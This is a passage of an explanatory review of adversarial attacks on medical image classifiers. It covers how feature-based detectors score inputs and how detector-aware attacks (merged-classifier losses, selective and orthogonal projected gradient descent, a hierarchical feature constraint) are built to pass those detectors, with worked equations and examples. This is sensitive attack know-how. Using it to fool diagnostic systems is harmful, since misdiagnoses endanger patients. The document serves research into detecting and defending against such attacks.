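### Attacking only the lesion

Most attacks change the whole image. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, confined the perturbation to the diseased area, on the theory that different networks all have to look there. One network outlines the lesion, and a second, the generator, produces a perturbation for that area. Li's group trained the generator to minimise

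L = −L_adv − L_CAM + 0.5 · L_LBP.

L_adv is the substitute's classification loss. L_CAM measures how far the attack shifts the substitute's attention, using a map of the image regions that contributed most to its prediction. L_LBP measures damage to the texture by checking whether each pixel is still brighter or darker than each of its eight neighbours. The generator therefore learns to cause errors and redirect attention while keeping the texture similar.

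The transfer tests used VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet and Inception-v3. The ranges below cover every pair of substitute and target, including pairs whose target combines all four networks.

| Attack success | LatAtk | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, 7 classes | 43–86% | 16–33% |
| Skin, 2 classes | 31–50% | 29–40% |
| Retina, 5 classes | 78–94% | 52–94% |
| Retina, 2 classes | 74–97% | 55–94% |

The advantage is large only for the seven-class skin task. The paper gives the attack's budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is hard to judge how subtle the attack is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 2.5 and 25 grey levels. The lesion-outlining network was trained only on skin images, so it may not have found the right areas on the retina.

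One of the comparisons also looks wrong. On the seven-class skin task, the strongest rival, an improved momentum attack, has the same success rate from all three substitutes, 57.81% against ResNet-50 and 41.34% against DenseNet. Perturbations computed on different networks are very unlikely to give success rates that match to two decimal places. LatAtk may well transfer better than plain PGD, but its lead over stronger transfer attacks is uncertain.

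### A success rate that barely responds to the attack

Curl and colleagues report the highest general transfer rates for medical images, 91% to 93% between transformers and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. They tested three transformers and four convolutional networks with seven attacks, four medical data sets and five budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. The substitute and target always came from the same family, which gives 3,500 combinations, including the white-box ones.

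Curl and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success in these transfer rates, as they do in their white-box rates, although the networks had no training on the medical tasks. They don't discuss how this affects the transfer rates. The argument below is an inference from their description and figures, not a published finding.

A network trained only on everyday photographs has no way to know which output stands for which tissue type or skin disease. If it guesses among the nine classes of the colon-tissue set, it is wrong 89% of the time before anyone attacks it. With the five classes of the retinal set, it is wrong 80% of the time. Let e be the share of clean images that the target gets wrong and s the attack's success rate on the rest. If the images that were already wrong stay wrong, the reported rate is

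R = e + (1 − e) · s.

A reported rate of 92% could mean that the target was wrong on 5% of clean images and the attack flipped 92% of the rest, or that the target was already wrong on 90% and the attack flipped only a fifth of the rest.

The results fit a large e. Transfer success between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew 16-fold, although it had ample room to rise. In Bortsova's experiments, by contrast, a larger budget usually made transfer attacks more damaging. The white-box rate on convolutional networks was also flat (93.1% to 94.1%), but this is weaker evidence because the attack may have already reached its maximum success rate at 2 grey levels.

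The choice of attack hardly mattered either. The six attacks that used a single substitute all had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although FGSM, BIM and momentum gave very different results in the benchmark on photographs. ResNet-50 was wrong 72.0% to 73.5% of the time and Inception-v3 81.2% to 82.4%, whichever substitute had produced the perturbation. The transfer rates depended on the target but hardly on the budget, attack or substitute, which suggests that they mostly reflect each target's own error rate.

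White-box attacks succeeded more often than transferred ones, so the perturbations clearly had some effect. The seventh attack, which combined several substitutes, also reached 92.3%. But it used gradients from all the networks in a family, apparently including the target, so it may not have been a transfer attack.

The same method of counting also distorts the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, though less. In that benchmark, nearly every weak attack has a "success rate" of about 40% against an adversarially trained network, probably because the network misclassifies almost that many clean images.

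Reporting each target model's accuracy on the unaltered test images would settle the matter. If the convolutional networks already misclassify about 75% of them and the transformers about 90%, the published transfer rates are mostly ordinary errors. That would trivially explain the main conclusion of Curl and colleagues, that attack success has little to do with the size or visibility of the perturbation.

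The remedy is to leave out these errors by using the standard success rate, as Mamede and colleagues did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) is stricter and uses only images that every substitute and target classified correctly. For these seven networks, filtering wouldn't be enough, because many of the remaining images would have been classified correctly only by chance. The networks would first need training on the medical tasks.

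## Why are ordinary attacks so easy to detect?

Ordinary attacks are easy to detect because they control only the network's final answer. The losses behind FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW depend only on the class scores, so they don't keep the inner-layer features within the range that clean images produce. A detector that uses those features can flag an image that looks normal to a radiologist. On medical images, several detectors have reached AUCs near 100% with perturbations limited to about one grey level, but only against attacks that didn't take the detector into account.

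### How detectors score an image

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged. They run the image through it, record the features f(x) of one or more layers, and score how unusual those features are.

Kernel density comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. It measures how closely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the penultimate layer:

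KD(x) = (1/|Xₖ|) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / σ²).

Here k is the predicted class, Xₖ is the set of training images of that class, and the sum runs over every image x′ in Xₖ. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3 adds only 0.0001. Without the minus sign, which appears to be missing from the equation in the paper by Ma and colleagues, the most distant images would contribute the most.

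If an attack makes the classifier read a healthy chest as pneumonia, the detector compares the image with real pneumonia cases. The density is low if the image's features don't resemble theirs. Feinman and colleagues tracked a few handwritten digits through BIM and saw the density for the true class fall while the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed around when the prediction changed.

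Density can miss an image that lands very close to the wrong class, so they added a second score, Bayesian uncertainty. The detector runs the same image through the network T times (usually 50), switches off a random selection of features each time, and measures how much the output probabilities pₜ vary:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ pₜ‖².

Suppose there are two classes. If every run gives the output (1, 0), both terms are 1 and the uncertainty is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the first term is still 1, but the average output is (0.5, 0.5), so the uncertainty is 0.5. An image just past the decision boundary should have high uncertainty, because small disturbances push it back and forth across the boundary.

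The classifier shouldn't be uncertain about an image far past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two ways. When the attack stopped as soon as the class changed, uncertainty rose for 83% of the images and density fell for 76%. When it ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4%, but density fell for 99%.

The Mahalanobis detector replaces the individual training images with a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix S for all classes, which describes how the features vary together around those means. The score is

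M(x) = max_c [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

the negative squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, but 25 if it is in the second. Ordinary distance would treat the two alike.

Lee and colleagues calculated this score in several layers and used logistic regression to weight the results. Before scoring an image, they also changed it slightly with a small sign step, like FGSM's but in the direction that improves the score. They did this because it separated normal and abnormal images more clearly.

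Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it, and the dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. In a solid block the number grows eightfold, and the dimension is 3. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated this from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours in feature space:

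LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is higher when an image's nearest neighbours are at similar distances from it. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. At distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The reasoning is that clean images lie near a low-dimensional surface, while an attack can change every pixel and so push the image off that surface in any direction, to where its neighbours tend to be at similar distances. In an illustration with one clean and one adversarial point, both had the same density and average distance to their neighbours, but the LID was 1.5 for the clean point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

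In practice the detector compares each image with only about 100 randomly chosen training images. It computes one LID value per layer and uses logistic regression to combine the values. LID and Mahalanobis distance remain standard baselines, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026).

The most direct approach is to train an ordinary classifier on the features of clean and adversarial images. Ma, Niu and colleagues, who had attacked the retinal, X-ray and skin networks, trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on the 128 penultimate-layer features and a support vector machine on a coarsely rounded version of those features. Such detectors need examples of attacks to train on and may recognise only similar attacks.

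### Near-perfect scores on three tasks

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on the three ResNet-50 classifiers they had already attacked. They perturbed the test images that each classifier got right, used about 80% of the test set to train the detectors, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the detectors' AUCs, with results for the three iterative attacks (BIM, PGD and CW) shown as a range.

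| Detector's AUC | Retina, FGSM | Retina, iterative | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, iterative | Skin, FGSM | Skin, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LID | 94% | 99–100% | 78% | 95–97% | 65% | 93–96% |
| Random forest on features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99–100% |
| Support vector machine on rounded features | 99% | 100% | 88% | 92–99% | 87% | 89–95% |

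Kernel density scored above 99% against every attack. LID did worst, especially against FGSM, where it scored only 65% on skin images. FGSM's single step disturbs the features less than an iterative attack does, and LID was apparently too coarse to detect the smaller change.

The perfect scores on skin images are somewhat suspect. FGSM failed to change the diagnosis of 30% of those images when it could change each pixel value by at most one grey level. Ma and colleagues don't mention removing failed attacks before the detection test or state which perturbation budget they used. If the failures stayed in, kernel density ranked even harmless FGSM images as more suspicious than every clean image. The features may be that sensitive, but a small difference in how the researchers processed the clean and adversarial images could produce the same result.

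They also tested whether a detector trained on one attack catches others. Detectors trained only on FGSM or only on PGD reached an AUC of 100% against each of the other attacks, on all three tasks. This overstates how well the detectors generalize, because the training and test data came from the same images. The detectors had already seen each clean image and an adversarial version of it, so only the attack was new. The text and the table caption are also inconsistent about which detector was used. If it was the one that used rounded features, according to the text, it did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, where its AUC was as low as 87% on skin images.

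Ma, Li and colleagues obtained cleaner evidence from everyday photographs by keeping the training and test images apart. They trained a LID detector on single-step attacks on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 92% against BIM run well past the decision boundary and 93% against an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner. Training on those attacks themselves raised the AUC to 100% and 99%, respectively. So detectors do generalise across ordinary attacks, but they perform somewhat worse on attacks they weren't trained on.

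Bayesian uncertainty generalised much less reliably. Trained on the same single-step attacks, it had an AUC of 3% against BIM run past the boundary, far worse than chance, because it had learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack and these images had lower uncertainty than clean ones. It was also weak on medical images. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2021) reports tests against BIM and PGD at 1/256 on retinal images and X-rays. Bayesian uncertainty had AUCs of only 49% to 62%, while five other detectors all had AUCs of at least 98.8%.

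### Learning only from clean X-rays

A detector doesn't need to see any attacks in advance. Li and Zhu (2020), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, fitted a single multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the features of clean chest X-rays. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained to recognise 14 diseases, and the features were the 1,024 values it computes just before the class scores. For a new image, the detector calculates

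ln p(f) = −½ [(f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ) + ln|S| + d ln 2π],

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of the clean features and d is 1,024. Only the first term depends on the image, so this is a Mahalanobis distance with one overall mean instead of one per class. The detector rejects an image if its score would put it among the lowest 5% of the training images.

Li and Zhu tested it on 1,000 clean X-rays and 1,000 adversarial ones for each attack. The perturbation budget was 0.02 for white-box attacks and 0.05 for transfer attacks computed on a ResNet-50. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are about 5 and 13 grey levels.

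| Detection score | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Transfer | 0.958 | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.957 |

The paper calls this score F1, a combination of precision and recall, but a system with no detector scores 0.5, as it would on plain accuracy. If the score is accuracy, 0.975 is exactly the result of catching all 1,000 adversarial images and wrongly rejecting 50 of the 1,000 clean ones, the 5% that the threshold allows. The detector would then have caught about 92% of the white-box FGSM images and 86% of the transferred PGD images.

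White-box iterative attacks were easier to detect than FGSM, but BIM and PGD were harder to detect when transferred from another network. Li and Zhu attribute this to iterative attacks maximising the disturbance in the features of the network they were computed on. A detector on that same network can measure the full disturbance, but much of it doesn't carry over to other networks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID also became ineffective on digits and CIFAR-10 when the adversarial examples came from another model.

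However, some of the X-rays that went undetected were probably harmless, because a missed image is a problem mainly if it also fools the classifier. Li and Zhu tested every transferred image, whether or not it changed the diagnosis, and the published scores don't separate the two groups. On a mixture of clean and PGD images, the classifier's AUC fell from 82% to 62% under a white-box attack, but only to 74% when the attack came from another network.

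### Cancer images and small budgets

Joel and colleagues compared five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, where a VGG16 network classified lesions as malignant or not. Two of the detectors were complete networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, which detected adversarial images from the pixels. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features extracted by a DenseNet-121. All five were trained on BIM images. The table shows their accuracy against BIM on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, at perturbation budgets of about one and two grey levels (0.004 and 0.008).

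| Detection accuracy | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 92% | 70% | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 87% | 91% | 69% | 81% | 81% | 84% |
| Random forest | 81% | 89% | 62% | 76% | 71% | 98% |

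The detectors also worked on attacks they weren't trained on. Against PGD at the smaller budget, the ResNet detector reached 100% on CT scans and mammograms and 90% on MRI.

These results are less uniform than those of Ma and colleagues, perhaps because the simpler detectors got their features from a different source. The random forest in the earlier experiment used features from the network under attack, while in the cancer experiment it used features from a separate DenseNet that the attacker hadn't been trying to fool. By Li and Zhu's reasoning, the attack should disturb those features less. The two complete networks did well on CT scans and mammograms without the attacked network's features, so the perturbations evidently leave a recognisable pattern in the pixels too.

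Joel and colleagues found that smaller perturbations were more likely to go unnoticed, but argued that they also do less harm. Their figures only partly support the second claim. PGD at 0.004 lowered the classifiers' accuracy from 75% to 26% on CT, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 92% to 8% on MRI. In each case the two accuracies add up to about 100%, so the attack seems to have reversed nearly every prediction, including those that had been wrong. The random forest's detection accuracy on mammograms was 67%, where guessing gives 50%, at a budget that already gave the attacker almost complete success.

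Training a detector on weaker attacks helps it recognise them, but when the training perturbations became too small, the attacked images differed too little from clean ones for the detector to learn the difference.

### Every iteration pushes the same way

Yao and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why attacks leave such clear traces. They stated it for two classes in 2021, and in 2023 gave a full proof and extended it to more classes. It concerns the last layer of the network, where each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate features:

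zₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ fᵢ + bₖ.

Suppose the attacker wants to change the diagnosis from class 0 (healthy) to class 1 (diseased). The loss to be minimised is the cross-entropy for class 1, L = −ln p₁. Differentiating through the softmax gives

∂L/∂z₀ = p₀ and ∂L/∂z₁ = p₁ − 1.

Feature i affects the first logit with weight wᵢ₀ and the second with weight wᵢ₁. The chain rule adds up the two effects, and because p₀ = 1 − p₁,

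∂L/∂fᵢ = p₀wᵢ₀ + (p₁ − 1)wᵢ₁ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁).

The factor 1 − p₁ is always positive and the weights don't change during the attack, so the gradient for each feature can shrink but never changes sign. Every iteration therefore pushes up the features that count more towards disease than towards health, and pushes down those that count more towards health.

In an invented example with two features, the first has weight 0.5 for healthy and 2.0 for diseased, and the second has weight 1.0 for healthy and 0.2 for diseased. The differences wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁ are −1.5 and 0.8. The image starts with feature values 1 and 3, and each iteration changes them by 0.6 and −0.32, a fixed distance against the gradient.

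| Iteration | Features (f₁, f₂) | Probability of disease | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 3.00) | 29% | (−1.07, 0.57) |
| 1 | (1.6, 2.68) | 56% | (−0.65, 0.35) |
| 2 | (2.2, 2.36) | 80% | (−0.29, 0.16) |
| 3 | (2.8, 2.04) | 93% | (−0.11, 0.06) |

The diagnosis changes after one iteration, but an attack with a fixed number of steps keeps moving the image in the same direction. The shrinking gradient doesn't slow it much, because a sign step ignores the gradient's size. If the first feature is rarely above 2 in real patients with the disease, the last two iterations move the image into a region where a detector can easily spot it.

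The CW loss, which uses the gap between the logits, has the same property. The gradient of z₀ − z₁ for feature i is wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁ until the attack reaches its target gap. This helps explain why a detector trained on one attack recognises others. Yao and colleagues measured how the features changed and found that they moved in similar directions across iterations and attacks.

With more than two classes and a target class c, the gradient becomes

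∂L/∂fᵢ = Σ_{k≠c} pₖ(wᵢₖ − wᵢ_c).

The gradient's sign now depends on the probabilities as well as the weights. Suppose a feature has weight 0.5 for the target class and weights 1 and 0 for two rival classes A and B. Its gradient is 0.5(p_A − p_B), which changes sign whenever the more probable rival becomes the less probable one. The attack is certain to push a feature up at every iteration only if the feature's weight is largest for the target class. It always pushes a feature down if that weight is smallest for the target class. If the weights of a ten-class network were random, each of these groups would contain about a tenth of the features.

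The theorem is correct, but its explanation is limited because it describes the gradient at the penultimate layer, and the attacker can change only pixels. Each pixel affects many features at once, so an iteration may move some features against their own gradients. The proof doesn't guarantee that the overall direction is stable, though measurements by Yao and colleagues suggest that it usually is.

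Moving an image in a fixed direction also doesn't necessarily make it an outlier. The direction that turns "healthy" into "diseased" is the one the network uses to separate the two groups, and clean images of diseased patients also lie further along it. An attacked image becomes an outlier if it moves too far, or if its other features don't change as they would in a real patient. The theorem doesn't specify how far the image moves or where clean images lie.

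As Yao and colleagues point out, the proof applies to any network with this kind of last layer, so it can't explain why attacks on medical images would be easier to detect than attacks on everyday photographs.

### Do medical attacks stand out more?

Ma and colleagues based their claim that attacks are easier to detect on medical images than on photographs on earlier results for photographs, where detectors often had AUCs below 80% against FGSM and BIM. For BIM, the comparison depends on when the attack stops. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Ma, Li and colleagues, kernel density had an AUC of 68% when BIM stopped as soon as the class changed, but 99% when it ran for a fixed number of steps. The medical version of BIM always ran for 40 steps, so the 100% AUC against it should be compared with the 99%, which leaves almost no difference.

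Whether FGSM attacks were easier to detect on medical images than on CIFAR-10 depended on the detector. Kernel density scored 65% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99% on the medical images, while LID scored 82% on CIFAR-10, 78% on X-rays and 65% on skin images.

Yao and colleagues made a closer comparison, using BIM to attack a ResNet-50 on both kinds of image. Their attacks had needed a budget of at least 0.5/256 on X-rays and 8/256 on CIFAR-10. The first column of figures therefore uses the smallest budget that works, and the other two use twice the smallest.

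| Detector's AUC | CIFAR-10, 8/256 | CIFAR-10, 16/256 | X-ray, 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76% | 88% | 100% |
| LID | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Neural network on features | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The X-ray attack at 1/256, twice the minimum needed for X-rays, is much easier to detect than the CIFAR-10 attack at 8/256, the minimum for CIFAR-10. When the CIFAR-10 attack is also set to twice its minimum, 16/256, the gap narrows to 12 points for kernel density, 10 for LID and at most 1 for the other three detectors. Medical attacks still seem to stand out more, but part of the reported difference comes from using larger perturbations than the medical networks require. Yao and colleagues also used 1/256 on their 3D brain scans, where BIM could already succeed at a small fraction of that size, and every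 detector they tried on the scans reached 100%.

Their CW results show that overshooting isn't the whole explanation. They set this attack to stop increasing the target class's lead once it reached roughly the average lead in each data set. Its images should therefore have had fairly ordinary class scores, yet kernel density still detected them with AUCs of 99.5% on retinal images and 99.2% on X-rays. The features must have been abnormal in some other way. Bayesian uncertainty, which had nearly failed against BIM and PGD, reached 93% and 98% against CW, probably because these images stayed closer to the decision boundary.

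### How far the features travel

The best evidence that medical networks differ from natural-image networks is a stress test by Yao and colleagues that ignored the diagnosis. They used BIM to raise or lower the average activation of a chosen layer as much as possible. In the 2021 version, they attacked a retinal network and a CIFAR-10 network, both ResNet-50s, with the same perturbation budget of 8/256. Higher-numbered layers are closer to the output.

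| Average activation | Retina, clean | Retina, lowered | Retina, raised | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, lowered | CIFAR-10, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 36 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| Layer 45 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.731 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.203 |
| Layer 48 | 0.375 | 0.098 | 2.048 | 0.190 | 0.148 | 0.264 |

In layer 48, the attack raised the average activation to 5.5 times its clean value on retinal images, but only to 1.4 times on CIFAR-10. The difference was smaller in layer 36, so the disturbance grew faster through the retinal network. These measurements indicate how far the attack moves the features, which the theorem does not specify. If the same attack budget moves medical features further, an attack that pushes steadily in one direction will take them out of the normal range sooner.

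CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the retinal ones, which could account for some of this. The 2023 version partly addresses this objection by adding chest X-rays and ImageNet. Using a budget of 1/256, it again found that medical features changed more. But the medical and natural-image networks still differed in their training data, number of classes and task, so the test shows that these medical networks are more sensitive, but not why.

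How easily a detector can spot an attack also depends on how much clean images vary, as well as on average activation. A shift of 1 stands out if clean images vary by 0.1, but not if they vary by 5. Li and Zhu argue that clean medical images vary less because clinics take them in standard positions with standard exposure. In their plot of the features, clean X-rays with different diseases formed a single cluster, and the adversarial images fell outside it. Their detector uses a single Gaussian, so it probably would not have worked without this pattern.

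Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation. In a late layer of ResNet-50, medical images activated only a small region, so even a slight distortion stood out, whereas photographs activated a large area that could hide it. They also mapped which parts of the image the network relied on. After an attack, these parts shifted from the lesion to unrelated areas in medical images, but only from the ear to the face in a photograph of a cat. The maps cover a few examples and don't measure how far the features moved relative to normal variation, which is what a detector responds to.

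The sensitivity that makes these attacks easy to detect also gives the attacker more control over the features. In the stress test, a tiny pixel change could lower a layer's activations as well as raise them. An attacker can use that control to keep the features close to normal by adding a term for them to the loss, as the hierarchical feature constraint does. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, a radiology paper from October 2026, describes the Mahalanobis detector as good against typical white-box attacks but vulnerable to those that adapt to the features it uses.

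## How are attacks adapted to pass detection?

An attacker adds the detector to the loss, so that the same gradient steps change the diagnosis and keep the detector from flagging the image. Researchers call this an adaptive or detector-aware attack. It has weakened every main type of detector described in the last section, including those with AUCs near 100% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It can do so without changing any pixel by more than one grey level.

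### One loss for two aims

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Their attack searched for the smallest distortion that worked, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

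Some of the detectors were neural networks. For these, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". The N real classes keep their logits zᵢ, and the extra class gets

z_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · max zᵢ,

where D is the detector's raw score, positive when it flags the image. If the largest real logit is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra class has a logit of 12 and wins. If D falls to −0.2, it has 8 and loses. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network, aimed at one of the real classes, therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector together.

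An attack adapted to pass detection succeeded every time against one detector on handwritten digits, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector used the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Evading it raised the distortion from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

Kernel density needed a different loss. Carlini and Wagner added the penalty

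max(−log KD(x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median of −log KD over the training images. The penalty reaches zero once the image lies in a denser region than half of the training images, so the attack stops spending effort on it. On the digits, this raised the distortion to 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need the penalty. In 80% of cases, an adversarial example made without any thought of the detector already had a higher density than the original image.

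The detector based on Bayesian uncertainty was the hardest to evade. The merged-classifier attack failed against it, with 60% of the attack's images still detected. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their loss function. The uncertainty depends on output probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance it against the other terms. They then made several copies of the network, each with a different fixed selection of features switched off, and attacked all of them at once, because the uncertainty is low when every copy gives the same wrong answer. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, though the changes remained invisible. This was the only detector of the ten that they did not consider completely broken.

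Keeping the detector secret did little to stop the attack. When the defender estimated the density from 95% of the digit images and the attacker estimated it from the other 5%, the attack worked just as well, with the same distortion.

### When the two aims conflict

Most detector-aware attacks minimise a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ · g(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the class the attacker wants and g is the detector's score, negative when the image passes. The sum can be low even though the attack has failed. Suppose both terms must be negative for the attack to succeed, and λ is 1. An image with L = 1 and g = −5 has a sum of −4, while one with L = −0.5 and g = −0.5 has a sum of −1. The optimiser prefers the first image, which passes detection easily but still gets the correct diagnosis.

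Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call this "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), because the attack has used up its budget on an aim it had already met. A better λ may fix it, but the right value differs between images and can change during a single attack. The density penalty above avoids some of the waste because it can't fall below zero.

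*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows how much the weight given to evading the detector can matter. Its unusual attack changes a picture so much that people no longer recognise it, while the network keeps its original, correct answer. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images on CIFAR-10. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's loss with a weight of 0.001 cut detection to 0%, and the attack still always succeeded. Its success fell to 77% with a weight of 0.05 and to 16% with 0.1. A second detector, fitted to different data, also missed the images that evaded the first.

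Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight. Their first method, selective gradient descent, checks before each step whether the classifier already gives the desired class. If not, the step lowers the classifier's loss; otherwise, it lowers the detector's score.

The two kinds of step can still undo each other, because the change that fools the classifier is often the change that alarms the detector. The second method, orthogonal projected gradient descent, removes the conflicting part of each step. Let u be the gradient of the classifier's loss and v the gradient of the detector's score. The attack moves against

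u − (u·v / v·v) v if the image is not yet in the desired class, and
v − (u·v / u·u) u if it is.

The printed equation has the two gradients the wrong way round inside the projection, but the text beside it describes this version.

As an invented example with two pixels, let u = (2, 1) be the negative gradient of the classifier's loss and v = (−2, 1) the negative gradient of the detector's score. A step of 0.1u lowers the loss by 0.5 but raises the detector's score by 0.3. Removing the part of u that lies along v leaves (0.8, 1.6). A step of 0.1 times this vector lowers the loss by 0.32 and leaves the detector's score unchanged, at least while both functions are close to linear. The attack makes slower progress on the classifier but doesn't need later steps to bring the detector's score back down.

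The paper's update uses the gradient itself, whereas ordinary PGD uses only its sign. Taking the sign of (0.8, 1.6) would give (1, 1), and a step of 0.1 in that direction would raise the detector's score by 0.1 again.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier so that attacks exploit them and leave a recognisable trace. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with another network that receives a transformed copy of the image, and the steganalysis detector uses statistics of neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Each detector was set to reject 5% of clean images, and the attack budget was 0.01, or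 about two and a half grey levels.

| Detector | Success in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not tested | 99% |

With a budget of eight grey levels, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The orthogonal method isn't always better, as the result for Dense Layer Analysis shows. If u and v point in nearly opposite directions, removing the conflict leaves the attack almost no gradient to follow, which may be what happened there. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because they replaced the original detector with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics. They showed that these statistics are easy to fake, but did not attack the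 published detector.

Both methods have since appeared in work on building detectors. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses selective gradient descent to test its own detector, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains detectors on attacks aimed at them, discusses the orthogonal version.

### The hierarchical feature constraint

The attacks so far require the attacker to know which detector is in use, or at least its type. Yao and colleagues looked for an attack that works without this knowledge. An attack that keeps the features normal at every layer should pass many feature-based detectors at once. To do this, an attacker can add a term called the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC) to BIM, PGD, CW or the momentum method.

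The attacker first runs clean training images of the target class through the classifier and records the features at each layer. To keep the numbers manageable, Yao and colleagues average each channel, the output of one filter, over the whole image. They then describe the features f of each layer by a Gaussian mixture model,

p(f) = Σₘ πₘ N(f | μₘ, Sₘ),

which is a sum of M bell-shaped clouds. Cloud m has its centre at μₘ, a shape given by the covariance matrix Sₘ, and a share πₘ of the images. Several clouds can describe a class with distinct subgroups, such as mild and severe cases of a disease, better than one can.

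At each iteration, the attack finds the most probable cloud for the image's current features in each layer, and adds a penalty for the distance to its centre:

J_HFC = Σ_l (λ_l / 2) (f_l − μ_l)ᵀ S_l⁻¹ (f_l − μ_l).

The sum runs over the layers l, and μ_l and S_l belong to the cloud chosen for that layer. The weight λ_l is 1 divided by the number of channels, so that wide layers don't dominate. The complete loss is the ordinary classification loss for the target class plus J_HFC, and the attack lowers it with small sign steps. Yao and colleagues used steps of 0.02/256 and 100 iterations for a budget of 1/256.

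In the two-feature network from the last section, plain iteration moved the features from (1, 3) to (2.8, 2.04), where the probability of disease was 93% but the first feature was abnormally high. Suppose clean images of diseased patients form one cloud centred on (1.8, 2.6), with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 and no correlation. At (2.8, 2.04), the first feature is five standard deviations above the centre, and the penalty pulls the features back towards the centre about a hundred times more strongly than the classification loss pushes them away. The combined loss is lowest at about (1.84, 2.55), where the features look like those of a clean image of a diseased patient and the probability of disease is 67%, which is enough to change the diagnosis.

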